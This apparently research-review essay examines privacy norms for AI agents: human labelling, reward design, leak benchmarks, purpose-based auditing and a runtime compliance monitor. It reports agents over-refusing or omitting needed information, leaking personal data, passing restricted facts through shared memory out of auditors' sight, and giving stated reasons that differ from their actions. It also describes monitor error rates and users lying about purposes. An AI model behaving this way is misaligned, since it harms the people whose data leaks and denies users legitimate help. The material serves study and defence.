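No log records whether a use of information fits the setting it came from. *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) collected human judgments of this from 599 people recruited online. Each read an invented scenario and two actions that AI models had proposed, such as two versions of an email. They marked whether each action leaked sensitive information and whether it left out something the task needed. Pairs of participants agreed about leaks 78.4% of the time and about omissions 75.8%.

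The two figures look similar, but some of that agreement is luck. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected if the judges answered at random, at their usual rates. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The judges marked about 58% of the versions as leaks, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.58² + 0.42² ≈ 0.51, and κ is 0.56. They marked only 16.5% as omissions, so they would often agree on "no" by chance. This raises the expected agreement to 0.165² + 0.835² ≈ 0.72, and κ for omissions is only 0.12.

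The judges never saw the emails and memories the model had read, so they could hardly notice a detail that both versions had left out. The low figure therefore doesn't show that people lack a shared idea of what a task needs. It is still a problem for training, because a developer who wants to prevent over-refusal needs reliable labels for omissions as well as leaks.

*CI-Work*, a benchmark of workplace tasks by Fu, Qin and colleagues, reports higher agreement. Three office employees judged whether each of 200 items belonged in a particular work message, and their agreement was 0.685 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of the measure for more than two judges. All three had taken corporate privacy training and then a tutorial on contextual integrity, so the higher figure may come from shared training as much as from clearer norms. Three people are also a small sample.

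Disagreement between judges limits a model's measured accuracy. Suppose that every case has a right answer and that each judge independently finds it with probability *a*. Two judges then agree with probability *a*² + (1 − *a*)². If they agree 78.4% of the time, *a* ≈ 0.88, so a model that was always right would match only about 88% of any one judge's labels. It would match about 96% of the labels chosen by a majority of three judges. But a majority vote only removes careless mistakes. If people disagree because they value privacy differently, voting makes the majority's view the rule for everyone.

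Models can learn these judgments fairly well. Tamber and colleagues trained three small models on the annotations, and their accuracy at predicting people's leak labels in unseen cases rose from 44–49% to 77–82%. The trained models matched people's labels about as often as two people agree with each other. However, the unseen cases came from the same generator as the training cases, so the results don't show how well the models would do in an unfamiliar setting.

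### Training a model to reason before it shares

In *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025) trained models to follow contextual integrity without collecting human labels. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (Lan, 2026) describes the method's four steps in detail.

1. GPT-4 invents the cases. It starts from a randomly chosen activity (such as writing an email), a domain (such as healthcare) and a transmission principle (confidentiality, proportionality or consent). It then writes a task, a list of information the task requires and a list of information the model should withhold, and mixes the two lists together. This produced 729 cases, of which 590 went into training.
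2. The model reasons before it answers. A prompt tells it to explain, for each piece of personal information, whether sharing it would be necessary, helpful, optional or inappropriate.
3. A program searches the final answer for keywords from both lists and calculates a reward.
4. The model writes several answers to each case, and training makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely in future.

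The reward is

*R* = |*A*<sub>present</sub>| / |*A*| − |*D*<sub>present</sub>| / |*D*|

where *A* is the set of required keywords, *D* is the set of restricted ones, and "present" means that they appear in the answer. An answer in the wrong format scores −1.

Suppose an invitation to Marta has to include four details and should leave out her surgery and home address. A draft with all four details that also mentions the surgery scores 4/4 − 1/2 = 0.5. A draft that includes everything scores 1 − 1 = 0, and a polite refusal scores 0 − 0 = 0. Giving a refusal the same reward as full disclosure is a sensible way to discourage over-refusal.

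On held-out cases of the same kind, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, included everything required and nothing restricted in 48.4% of its answers, up from 29.7%. Mistral-7B's share rose from 24.5% to 73.4%.

PrivacyLens, a benchmark that Yijia Shao and colleagues published in 2024, provides a harder test of whether the training carries over to tool use. The model gets the record of an agent's work so far, such as the emails the agent has read, and must produce the final action. The records are much longer than the training cases, and people checked the privacy norms. Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* reports the results, with helpfulness scored from 0 to 3.

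| Model | Leaks, before | Leaks, reasoning prompt only | Leaks, after training | Helpfulness, before | Helpfulness, prompt only | Helpfulness, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 47.9% | 28.8% | 31.1% | 1.78 | 1.17 | 1.84 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.3% | 44.8% | 33.7% | 1.99 | 2.13 | 2.08 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.2% | 21.3% | 18.5% | 1.05 | 1.29 | 1.18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 52.9% | 42.8% | 33.9% | 2.37 | 2.27 | 2.30 |

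The training carries over, though three of the four models still leaked in about a third of cases. Llama's overall leak rate didn't improve, but it had started low partly because the model was so unhelpful. Among its helpful answers, leaks fell from 38.9% to 29.4%.

A model trained this way learns GPT-4's judgments of what is proper. The keyword search is also crude, as Lan acknowledges, and would probably miss a draft that used "operation" instead of "surgery".

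A more serious limit is that every training case treats the user's task as acceptable. Like data minimisation, the reward therefore gives the model no reason to refuse when the task is to list Marta's mornings. The model learns to leave out what the task doesn't need or the recipient shouldn't have, but it doesn't learn the part of a purpose rule that requires refusing an unacceptable task.

### Human comments and separate goals

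Tamber and colleagues compared this keyword reward with two rewards based on their human annotations. One came from a model trained to predict people's preferences and leak labels. The other came from a model without that training, which compared new answers using what people had written about two earlier answers to the same case. These are the results for Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, a small open model.

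| Reward used in training | Answers that leak | Answers that omit something needed | Answers that do neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 56.1% | 53.4% | 19.1% |
| Keyword search | 38.3% | 61.5% | 21.9% |
| Model trained on human labels | 27.8% | 62.4% | 26.1% |
| Model that reads human comments | 28.6% | 51.2% | 32.6% |

The first two rewards reduced leaks partly by making the model say less. The model that read the comments roughly halved the leaks without adding omissions, perhaps because a written reason, unlike a yes-or-no label, explains why a detail mattered in that case. Two thirds of the answers still had at least one fault. The researchers had chosen scenarios in which models leak, so the rate would presumably be lower in ordinary use.

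*It Takes Two* (2026) takes a different approach to the same problem. It argues that a single score confuses two goals, sharing what the task needs and withholding the rest. Its method first has the model explain why each item in Lan's cases belongs on its list. Two copies of the model then act as teachers. One reads the reasons for sharing, and the other reads the reasons for withholding. Training minimises

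λ KL(π ‖ π<sub>share</sub>) + (1 − λ) KL(π ‖ π<sub>withhold</sub>)

Here π gives the student model's probabilities for the next word, KL measures how far they depart from a teacher's, and λ sets each teacher's weight. The student does best by choosing words to which both teachers assign high probability. According to *It Takes Two*, this method consistently beat the keyword reward at satisfying both goals.

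The paper also defines ideal behavior as writing exactly what the model would have written if it had never seen the restricted information. This standard works for most leaks, but it would discourage considerate uses, such as choosing a later date for Marta's talk because of her surgery.

Labels can also come from written standards. *Context Reasoner* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025) treats privacy as compliance with existing standards and uses reinforcement learning to train models on it. This requires fewer personal opinions, but it can't help where nobody has written a rule.

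### Knowing the norm and breaking it

A model that can judge a use correctly doesn't always act on its judgment. In PrivacyLens, Shao and colleagues found a sharp gap between how models answered questions about privacy and what they did as agents. In the *PrivacyFlow* pilot study, an agent had 87 privacy failures in 240 steps. Of these, 67 were in steps where it completed the user's task, so a user who checked only whether the task was done would have missed most of the failures.

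PrivacyChecker, a tool from Microsoft researchers, is designed to close this gap without retraining the model. Before the agent acts, a prompt instructs the model to list each flow of information in the planned action and describe it using contextual integrity's five parameters. The model then decides whether to allow or withhold each flow, gives a reason, and applies any extra guidelines, such as keeping phone numbers private. On PrivacyLens, the tool cut the leak rate from 33.1% to 8.3% with GPT-4o and from 36.1% to 7.3% with DeepSeek-R1.

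Those tests gave the agent a ready-made history. The researchers also tested o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, with live tools such as Gmail and Notion. With an ordinary instruction to respect privacy, its leak rate rose from 17.4% in the ready-made tests to 24.3% in live tasks with two tools. With PrivacyChecker, it stayed at about 7%. In tasks with three tools, the rate was 16.7% with PrivacyChecker and 28.6% with the ordinary instruction. PrivacyChecker therefore worked about as well with live tools as with ready-made histories, but less well on more complicated tasks.

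Some errors come from missing facts. CI-Bench, a 2024 benchmark with 44,000 generated dialogues and emails, found that assistants struggled with finer judgments about which flows of personal data were appropriate. In *Privacy Reasoning in Ambiguous Contexts*, Yi (2025) used models' own explanations to find what was unclear about a situation, then filled in the missing context. This improved precision by up to 13.3% and recall by up to 22.3%. These gains are a reason for an agent to ask the user when the recipient's role or the purpose of the task is unclear.

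Giving a model tools can also make it refuse less often. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) gave eight open models the same harmful requests in conversation and with tools to carry them out. Refusal rates fell by between 15.5 and 84.4 percentage points when the models had tools. The requests covered harm in general, so the drop for privacy requests alone could be larger or smaller. Still, a developer can't assume that a model that declines to describe Marta's mornings in a chat will also decline to compile them with a search tool.

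### How often agents leaked in 2026

Three benchmarks published in 2026 measure how often agents send personal information to someone who shouldn't have it. In CI-Work, an agent searches workplace records and writes to a manager, a colleague or an outsider. AgentCIBench, the benchmark in *Capable but Careless*, uses six everyday applications, including a calendar and a to-do list. AgentCIScope uses eleven, including Gmail and PayPal.

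| Benchmark | Cases | Models or agents tested | Cases with a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| CI-Work | 125 | 9 | 15.8% to 50.9% |
| AgentCIBench | 117 | 15 | 13.7% to 98.3% |
| AgentCIScope | 936 | 12 | 32.5% to 94.4% |

In AgentCIBench, 12 of the 15 agents leaked in more than half of the scenarios. AgentCIBench and AgentCIScope deliberately selected scenarios that had made other agents leak, so their leak rates don't estimate everyday risk. The differences between agents are more informative. In AgentCIScope, every agent completed at least 93% of the tasks, but Claude Opus 5 leaked in 32.5% when it ran in Claude Code, while Gemini 3.8 Flash leaked in 94.4%. The software around the model matters too, since Claude Opus 5 leaked in 43.6% of tasks when it ran in OpenClaw, another agent system.

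Larger models aren't reliably better. Fu and colleagues compared three sizes of GPT-4.1 and found that the larger ones passed on more of the information the task needed but also leaked more. They suggest that small models overlook sensitive details in long documents, which protects privacy by accident, while large ones try harder to satisfy the user. Lan found that larger models generally did better, but his cases were short and neatly organised, which may explain the difference.

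Current agents seem to have learned a rule about types of information more than one about purpose. In AgentCIScope, they leaked 17.1% of the credit-card details and 29.4% of the US Social Security numbers they were supposed to protect, but 76.5% of the booking details and 84.7% of the personal preferences. A card number looks secret in any setting, while a booking, like Marta's running route, looks harmless until someone considers who will read it.

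Models also leak inconsistently from run to run, which suggests they have not learned a rule. If they had, they would break it in the same places each time. When Guo and colleagues ran every task five times, the share of tasks with at least one leak rose by between 4 and 19 percentage points. An abstract quoted in Schneier on Security's *LLMs and Contextual Integrity* (2026) reports a similar result for GPT-5, whose violations rose from 0.1% to 9.6% as the number of tasks increased from 1 to 40. Running the same prompt five times raised violations to 25.1%, and the model leaked different facts each time.

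Small error rates add up over many tasks. If an agent avoids a leak on each task with probability *p*, and its mistakes are independent, it gets through *n* tasks without a leak with probability *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. The agents in the *PrivacyFlow* study avoided leaks in 68.1% to 89.5% of single tasks. By this formula, between 10% and 51% of six-task sequences would be free of leaks, which is close to what the study measured. An agent that avoided leaks on 99% of tasks would have only a 37% chance of getting through 100 tasks without one.

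### Withholding too much

An agent can have a low leak rate because it does less. In AgentCIBench, Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 13.7% of scenarios and GPT-5.4 in 18.8%, but Claude refused only 1.7% of the tasks, while GPT-5.4 refused 41.9%. Among the tasks they attempted, Claude leaked in 14.0% and GPT-5.4 in 32.4%. In CI-Work, DeepSeek-R1 had the fewest violations but delivered only 53% of the information its messages needed, compared with 93% for GPT-5.

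Telling a model to be careful with personal data can reduce leaks, but it can also make the model leave out information the task needs. With a privacy prompt, Claude Opus 4.7's leaks in PrivacyAlign fell from 34.1% to 22.8%, but its omissions rose from 10.8% to 16.5%. GPT-5.5's leaks fell from 23.3% to 14.5%, and its omissions also fell slightly. In CI-Work, a prompt based on Lan's reasoning step reduced GPT-5's violations from 27.8% to 22.1%, but the share of needed information GPT-5 delivered also fell, from 93.0% to 84.9%.

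*Capable but Careless* tested a prompt that told agents to name the recipient, and what would be appropriate to tell that person, before writing anything. Across three models, leaks in attempted tasks fell from 51.7% to 16.2%, and the share of tasks in which the agent included everything required rose from 63.2% to 86.3%. One of the three, GPT-5.4, had been refusing many tasks, and the prompt may have shown it how to do them safely. The result supports teaching models to consider the recipient instead of just warning them about privacy.

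### A comparison nobody has made

No study seems to have trained or tested a source rule and a purpose rule on the same model with the same tasks. The closest is another experiment in *Capable but Careless*, in which a separate model filtered sensitive details out of each draft without any information about the task. Leaks fell from 37.7% to 10.2%, but the share of drafts with everything the task required also fell, from 63.3% to 22.5%. Prompts that let the agent take the task into account left slightly more leaks, between 12.5% and 15.4%, but increased the share of complete drafts. So an agent needs information about the task to decide well what to remove. The experiment didn't test a source rule, though, because the filter used the content of the drafts and had no information about where the details came from.

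A proper comparison would start with several copies of one model. The researchers would train one copy on labels taken from access records, another on human judgments of purpose, and a third on both rules in order. A fourth copy would get no training, and software would enforce the source rule for it. Many of the test cases would have to be ones where the rules disagree, as in two of these four:

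| | The use fits the setting | The use doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|
| The source rule allows it | Write to Marta at her work address | List where she will be each morning |
| The source rule forbids it | Guess her hospital password to avoid a clash with her appointment | Guess it to find out what is wrong with her |

The researchers would need two scores. One would measure how often each copy followed its own rule in settings it wasn't trained on. The other would measure how often people found the result acceptable. These people should not be the ones who wrote the purpose labels, or the second copy would have an unfair advantage. Without both scores, a model that had learned a bad rule perfectly would look the same as one that had learned a good rule. Both scores should count leaks, wrongful refusals and missing details. The tests should be repeated, and should cover chat, tool use, and the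 start and end of long tasks.

Some tasks should also have the user as the recipient, because CI-Work, AgentCIBench, AgentCIScope and PrivacyBench count only leaks to other people. If the user asked for the list of Marta's mornings, the copy trained on sources would probably follow its rule and produce it every time. The copy trained on purposes would probably refuse more often, but it would sometimes produce the list, and sometimes refuse to help the friend who only wants to know where Saturday's run starts. Nobody has measured how often it would make either mistake.

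## Which rule can an outsider check?

A regulator or a hospital's privacy officer has to judge an agent by what it did, although good test scores may reassure a developer. If two such reviewers separately apply a rule to the same records and keep reaching different verdicts, the rule isn't auditable.

### What an auditor needs under each rule

Under a source rule, an auditor needs to know where each item came from, who may receive it, which messages the agent used it in, and who received those messages. The auditor then compares the permitted recipients with the actual ones. If the message about Marta's surgery may go only to the user, and the log shows that the agent sent the other speakers a draft based on it, the agent broke the rule. Two auditors would agree about that, and a program could do the same check.

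It is hard to record which items went into a message. A model that has read twelve emails can repeat a fact from one of them in new words. Software that tracks sources must either assume that everything the model writes afterwards draws on all twelve, which causes label creep, or risk missing a leak. The list of recipients can also have gaps. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) points out that an audit of final outputs misses what agents send to each other.

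Under a purpose rule, an auditor needs a purpose declared before the agent acted, a log of what the agent did, and a way to decide whether those steps served the purpose. Whether the declared purpose is compatible with the one the data was collected for is a separate legal question. Deciding whether the steps served the purpose has been the hardest part to automate. *Privacy through Accountability* describes an algorithm that checks incomplete logs against privacy laws written in logic. The algorithm can automatically check conditions about the order of events, but someone must check conditions about purposes and beliefs by other means.

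### What it means to act for a purpose

*Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2012) gave the first formal definition of acting for a purpose. An action is for a purpose if the person chose it as part of a plan to serve that purpose as well as possible. The paper's main example is a hospital physician who takes an X-ray and then sends the patient's record to his own private practice for a special test. He says he did it to reach a diagnosis, but he also profits from the referral.

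They model planning as a Markov decision process, a mathematical description of choices that someone makes one after another when the results are partly down to chance. It consists of:

- the states the world can be in;
- the actions available;
- the probability *t* of reaching each new state after an action;
- a reward *r* for each action in each state, which here measures how well the action serves one particular purpose;
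- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

A strategy σ specifies an action for every state. Its value in state *s* is the immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the states that may follow:

*V*(σ, *s*) = *r*(*s*, σ(*s*)) + γ Σ<sub>*s*′</sub> *t*(*s*, σ(*s*))(*s*′) · *V*(σ, *s*′)

A strategy is best if it has the highest possible value in every state. Tschantz and colleagues also rule out strategies with redundant steps, so an action that neither helps nor hinders the purpose doesn't count as being for that purpose.

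In one example, a physician can make a diagnosis from the X-ray 90% of the time. Otherwise, the physician must send the record away for a special test, which works 80% of the time. A diagnosis is worth 12, multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for each step it takes. When the X-ray is clear, diagnosing at once is worth 12γ, while sending the record first delays the diagnosis and reduces its value to 12γ². The best plan for treatment is therefore to send the record only when the X-ray is unclear. Sending it then counts as use for treatment, even if the test fails.

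Tschantz and colleagues surveyed people recruited online to find out whether they use the word "purpose" this way, and kept 187 responses. Each participant read four versions of a story in which a hospital case worker shares a patient's record with an outside specialist. The hospital's policy allowed such sharing only for the purpose of treatment.

| Case worker's only goal | Did the treatment work? | Said the worker obeyed the policy |
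|---|---|---|
| To treat the patient | Yes | 97% |
| To treat the patient | No | 95% |
| To cut the hospital's costs | Yes | 24% |
| To cut the hospital's costs | No | 17% |

The worker's goal mattered far more to participants than the result, as the definition predicts. The stories stated the goal outright, which may have prompted participants to think about plans and also gave them information that an auditor rarely has.

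### The audit test

An auditor sees actions and has to work back to possible plans. Write *B*(*p*) for all the sequences of actions that a best plan for purpose *p* could produce, and *L* for the sequences that are consistent with the log. If the rule says that the agent may act only for *p*, then

*L* ∩ *B*(*p*) = ∅

shows a violation, because nobody who was planning for *p* would have left that log. If the two sets overlap, the auditor can't conclude that the agent complied, since a best plan for some other purpose might produce the same actions. When the X-ray is unclear, the physician who wants to treat his patient and the physician who wants the fee both send the record. Tschantz and colleagues call this "tenable deniability" and consider it practically impossible to prove compliance in realistic cases.

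They find this tolerable because the physician did the right thing, even if for the wrong reason. That is less comforting when the action gives someone information, because that person can still use it for the wrong reason later.

A rule may instead forbid a purpose, such as marketing. If no best plan for marketing could have produced the log, the agent obeyed the rule. If one could have, the auditor can't tell whether the agent obeyed. Many innocent logs will also fit a forbidden purpose, so Tschantz and colleagues advise auditors to investigate such a log only if no permitted purpose explains it.

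The test works well on the house sale. Suppose the declared purpose is to check that Marta owns the house. Reporting the owner's name after reading the register entry earns a reward of 1, everything else earns 0, and γ is 0.9.

| What the log shows | Value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Open the register entry, report the name | 0.9 | Fits the purpose |
| Open the running route, open the register entry, report the name | 0.81 | Violation |
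| Open the register entry, report the name, open the running route | 0.9, with a redundant step | Violation |

The running route doesn't help establish who owns the house, so looking it up either delays the answer or adds a redundant step. No best plan for checking ownership includes that lookup, whatever the value of γ. An auditor who finds it in the log can therefore conclude, without asking anyone about motives, that the agent wasn't acting only to check ownership. But the first log would look the same if the user had wanted only to confirm where Marta lives.

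### Can auditors use this test on agents?

The definition is convincing, but the test would be hard to run on an agent that searches the web. The auditor has to model everything the agent could have done as well as what it did. In the 2012 experiments, a model with 16,250 states took up to 70 minutes to check on a small laptop. Today's much faster computers don't solve the problem, because nobody can list the states of the open web.

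The test is also very strict. An agent that carelessly reopened a register entry it had already read would fail, just like one that looked up Marta's route. Tschantz and colleagues admit that their model holds people to unrealistically high standards of planning. An auditor of agents could reasonably ignore wasted steps that involve no personal information.

An agent also starts without knowing which page has the answer, so it may open an irrelevant one in good faith. Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2013), in *Purpose Restrictions on Information Use*, switched to a model that represents information explicitly, which suits this problem better. Tasks with several purposes are even harder to check. Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2011), in *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies*, noted that most people pursue several purposes at once and choose plans that serve as many of them as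 possible. An assistant that is inviting Marta and booking a hall for the talk does the same.

An organisation can avoid these problems by running the test in advance and turning the results into a simple rule. The 2012 paper does this for a regional store of medical records, which physicians may read only for treatment. Instead of reading a stranger's record, a physician could spend the time on medical literature that would help every patient. If the chance of seeing a particular patient is 1 in 10,000, reading the record has to improve that patient's treatment about 9,700 times as much as the literature would. The organisation could therefore tell physicians not to open a record unless they have a reason to expect the patient, which an auditor can check without mathematics.

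Another method is to compare each request with earlier requests for the same purpose and flag the unusual ones. "Hippocratic Databases" proposed this. Tschantz and colleagues think it may be practical, but note that it can miss violations and flag innocent requests. It may suit a large AI developer better than it suited a hospital. The developer's agents may have checked thousands of property registers, and very few of those tasks will have involved a running club, so a request that did would stand out.

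### A monitor for declared purposes

*Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (Kahani, Barati and Addae, 2026) describes a monitor called C-Trace. It relies on a policy that someone writes before the agent starts work, so it doesn't have to determine what the agent was planning. The policy assigns each tool a declared purpose and lists the types of data each purpose needs. In the paper's example of an online shop, the refund tool's purpose is "support", which needs an email address and an order number.

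C-Trace reads every message and tool call and makes four checks, each based on a principle of the GDPR:

- **Consent.** If a purpose requires consent, the application must already have recorded it. A customer who types "I already consented to marketing yesterday" hasn't created such a record.
- **Undeclared purposes.** The agent can't export a customer's address for analytics if the policy doesn't list analytics.
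- **Over-collection.** Every type of data in a tool call must be one that its purpose needs, so the agent can't pass on a date of birth to process a refund.
- **Recall after erasure.** Once someone has asked the shop to erase their data, the agent may not disclose it again.

If a step fails a check, the monitor blocks it or removes the offending data. The checks depend on the history of the conversation, which ordinary privacy filters don't track. In the tests, a widely used filter called Presidio stopped many attempts to collect too much data but let through nearly all the marketing emails sent without consent.

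Kahani and colleagues tested C-Trace on agents for a shop, an airline, a clinic and a bank, with 400 attack conversations for each. They set up the agents to carry out requests without objecting, so the results would measure only the monitor. When the monitor recognised every piece of personal data, it stopped every violation and blocked no ordinary request. This result mainly confirms that the code matches the rules. They then made the monitor miss some data, and later made it detect data that wasn't there. The table gives the worst result across the agents and types of attack.

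| Error rate | Violations that got through when the monitor missed data | Ordinary requests wrongly blocked when it saw extra data |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 12% | 16% |
| 25% | 33% | 24% |
| 50% | 60% | 54% |

Kahani and colleagues also wrote the policy in Rego, a standard policy language, so an outside auditor can run it on a stored log with ordinary software. The Rego version and the original gave identical verdicts on all 720 test logs. The researchers also gave a language model the text of the GDPR, without their rules, and asked it to judge 251 of the violations. Its verdicts matched the test's in 100% of the erasure cases, 99% of the over-collection cases and 91% of the purpose cases, but only 71% of the consent cases. An outsider who runs the written policy should therefore get the same verdicts, but one who starts from the law may disagree about what it requires.

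The monitor can't tell whether a tool call served the purpose the policy assigns to it. If an employee looks up a customer out of curiosity without saying so, the call counts as "support" and passes. The policy also works best when each tool has a narrow job. A web browser serves almost any purpose, so tying it to one means little unless someone writes a new policy for each task. If the policy for the house sale listed only the owner's name as necessary, the monitor would flag the running route as over-collection. But someone could just as easily declare "daily schedule" as a purpose that needs an address and a route, and the monitor would allow the list of Marta's mornings.

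### Improper steps behind a clean answer

C-Trace checks each step because an agent can mishandle information without the final answer showing it. *AgentSCOPE* (Ngong, Murugesan and colleagues, 2026) gave seven OpenAI and Anthropic models 62 tasks for an invented user, Emma, whose email, calendar, contacts and files they could read. In one task, Emma asks the agent to tell her manager that she is ill, and it looks at her calendar, which also contains a fertility consultation. Depending on the model, 24% to 40% of the final outputs leaked information, but 82% to 94% of the tasks involved an improper flow of information at some step.

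The higher range measures more than the agents' behaviour. Most of the violations happened when Emma put more in her request than the agent needed or when a tool returned too much, and the agent controlled neither. It would be fairer to hold the agent responsible for requesting too much data and for what it passes on, and to hold a calendar's designers responsible if the calendar can't show free times without the details of each appointment.

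The study also shows that the verdict can depend heavily on the auditor. Ngong and colleagues checked the same kinds of records with a keyword search and with a language model that considered contextual integrity's five parameters. For GPT-4.1, the keyword search found an improper flow in 61% of tasks, compared with 92% for the language-model check. For GPT-5, the figures were 53% and 82%. The researchers plausibly conclude that the keyword search misses violations, but they report no comparison with human judges, so some of the gap could be false alarms from the language model. The Singapore and Korean AI safety institutes similarly report that automated and human graders may reach inconsistent results because they judge a task and its context differently (SG AISI and KR AISI, 2026).

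An agent system shared by colleagues has more places to check. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand et al., 2026) contains 265 workplace scenarios, such as discharging a hospital patient or assigning IT work. Each fact has one label for whether the task's decision rules make it relevant and another for which colleagues may see it, much like the list of readers in a provenance label.

Human annotators agreed with the relevance labels, which concern purpose, in 86.5% of cases and with the visibility labels, which concern recipients, in 80.6%. This suggests that recipients are not always easier to check than purposes. Agreement on relevance was probably higher because the tasks had written decision rules, while the visibility labels depended partly on what a person's role would normally entitle them to see. The annotators were IT specialists who looked only at IT tasks, so the difference may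 not hold elsewhere. But it suggests that a precise written rule matters at least as much for auditing as the choice between source and purpose.

The scenarios also show how violations can move out of an auditor's sight. Gupta and colleagues tested a system in which every user has an agent and the agents message each other directly. With GPT-5.6 Sol and the strictest privacy instruction, adding memory reduced the share of inappropriate facts in the agents' messages from 9.9% to 6.4%, so an auditor who read only the messages would report an improvement. But more restricted facts reached the wrong people, because the agents saved them in memory that other users' agents could read. Depending on the privacy instruction, the share of restricted facts that reached the wrong people was 14.9% to 28.0% without memory and 35.6% to 50.0% with it.

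Looking for obviously private material wouldn't help an auditor much either. When a single agent served everyone, it passed on only 0.2% of the personal facts unrelated to the task, but 42.9% of the facts that looked relevant but were excluded by the decision rules. An auditor has to know those rules to notice the second kind of mistake.

### A model's stated reasons

Many agents write out a plan or an explanation as they work. An auditor might hope to find the agent's purpose there instead of inferring it from the log.

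An agent's stated reasons are weak evidence that it complied. The PrivacyLens tests showed that models often answer questions about privacy correctly and then leak the same kind of information when they act. An agent's explanation may also just repeat what the user said the task was for, which adds no independent evidence about the user's aims.

Written reasoning can also make an agent look worse than it is. A model may mention a private fact only to decide against using it. Gupta and colleagues point out that if any mention counted as a violation, this model would look the same as one that leaked the fact. They therefore separated the work into two stages, gathering information and making the decision, and measured what the first stage passed to the second.

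An auditor can still test an agent's stated reason against its actions. If the agent records that it is checking who owns a house and then opens a running club's page, the mismatch is good evidence of a violation. If the actions match the stated reason, the auditor can't be sure that the stated reason was the real one.

### Logs that become profiles

Regulators increasingly expect the records that audits depend on. The EU's AI Act requires logging, transparency and human oversight for high-risk systems. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, conclude that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the Act's essential requirements if its behaviour changes in ways that nobody can trace. They advise providers to start by listing all the agent's external actions, data flows and connected systems, and the people it affects. They classify an agent that screens job applicants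 as high-risk, but not ordinary web research in itself.

Detailed logs conflict with data minimisation. A full log of the task about Marta's mornings would contain her address and running route, so it would be the kind of profile the rule is meant to prevent. Blocking a step doesn't solve this, because C-Trace's audit log also records blocked events. Spain's regulator has warned that shared logs can merge information from separate activities. PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026) describes risk-management standards for agents. Among the privacy threats the standards list is comprehensive logging that creates an infrastructure for surveillance.

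Auditing conflicts more with privacy under a purpose rule. An auditor can often check sources and recipients with a reference number for each item, its label and the recipient's name. To check purpose, the auditor also needs the task, the order of the steps and often the content. Erasure is especially hard to check, because a monitor can detect that an agent has mentioned someone who asked to be forgotten only if it keeps some record of who that person was.

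Developers can reduce the conflict by recording types of data instead of the data itself. An entry such as "home address and running route, combined for the user" would let an auditor detect the list of Marta's mornings. It wouldn't help with subtler leaks, such as a meeting agenda whose wording reveals a confidential audit. For those, a developer could keep the full text briefly and let only auditors read it.

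None of this helps Marta if the only log is on the user's computer. She doesn't know that the agent looked her up, and no outside auditor has any reason to ask for the record.

### The state of shared standards

Auditors can compare agents from different companies only if the companies record similar things, and so far companies have few common standards to follow. According to Nannini and colleagues, the European standard for logging under the AI Act was still a working draft in early 2026 and was planned to be finished by the end of the year. The EU's AI Office had not yet published any guidance specifically about agents. The Council of Europe's *Draft Guidelines on Privacy and Data Protection* (2026), which cover systems based on language models, had not been finalized as of May.

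Rijo (2026), in *Only 14 of 29 AI products let users stop ad data sharing*, reports that neither MCP, the protocol that connects agents to tools, nor A2A, which connects agents to each other, has a field for privacy. So when one agent sends Marta's address to another, A2A has no standard place to record who may receive it or what it is for. An auditor who has only the second agent's log may be unable to apply either rule.

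MLCommons, an industry consortium best known for testing AI hardware and software, published a first draft of its *Agent Privacy Risk Taxonomy* on 1 October 2026. The draft sorts 25 ways an agent can mishandle personal information into five domains and sets out a six-stage method for tracing an incident from its trigger to the resulting harm (Rijo, 2026, *MLCommons catalogues 25 privacy risks posed by AI agents*). A common method would help auditors describe the same incident in the same way. The draft is open for comment and is not binding. MLCommons aims to have benchmarks based on it in 2027.

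Its stated goal is data minimisation, which wouldn't rule out the list of Marta's mornings. A benchmark based on the taxonomy would therefore also have to test whether the agent should have accepted the task.

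## Which rule holds up when the task is misdescribed?

An agent decides whether to accept a task partly based on what it is told about who is asking and why. Three kinds of people or systems may mislead it. The user may lie about his reason. Another party in the conversation, such as a hotel's booking agent, may invent a need for someone's data or falsely claim that person has agreed to share it. The author of a document the agent reads may claim an authority he doesn't have.

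A simple source rule ignores the user's reason for asking, so lying about it doesn't change the result. The man who wants to wait outside Marta's house gets the list of her morning activities whether he lies or not. A purpose rule leads to a better decision when he is honest, but it may lose that advantage when he lies.

### A user who lies about the reason

Anyone can type a good reason, so a good reason is weak evidence. Bayes' rule shows how weak:

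odds of malice after the story = odds before × P(story | malicious) ÷ P(story | honest)

If malicious users tell a story as often as honest users do, the last two terms cancel and the agent learns nothing from hearing it. If malicious users choose whichever story works best, they may tell it more often than honest users do, which would make a good reason slight evidence of malice. A reason is informative only when lying is harder or riskier than telling the truth, for example if the user has to sign in with an account that the running club gives its coaches.

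A purpose rule still limits what the lie obtains. Someone who poses as Marta's coach can get her training times, but a coach has no use for her entry in the property register. As before, *S* is what passes the source gate and *N*(*t*) is what task *t* justifies. If *T* is the set of tasks he could make the agent believe, then over several requests he can get

*S* ∩ ⋃<sub>*t*∈*T*</sub> *N*(*t*)

which means everything that at least one believable story would justify. He could be the coach on Monday and a friend sending flowers on Thursday, then combine the training times with the address himself. An agent that remembered both requests might notice. But remembering them means keeping a record of his interest in Marta across unrelated tasks, which is the kind of shared memory that Spain's regulator wants organisations to divide.

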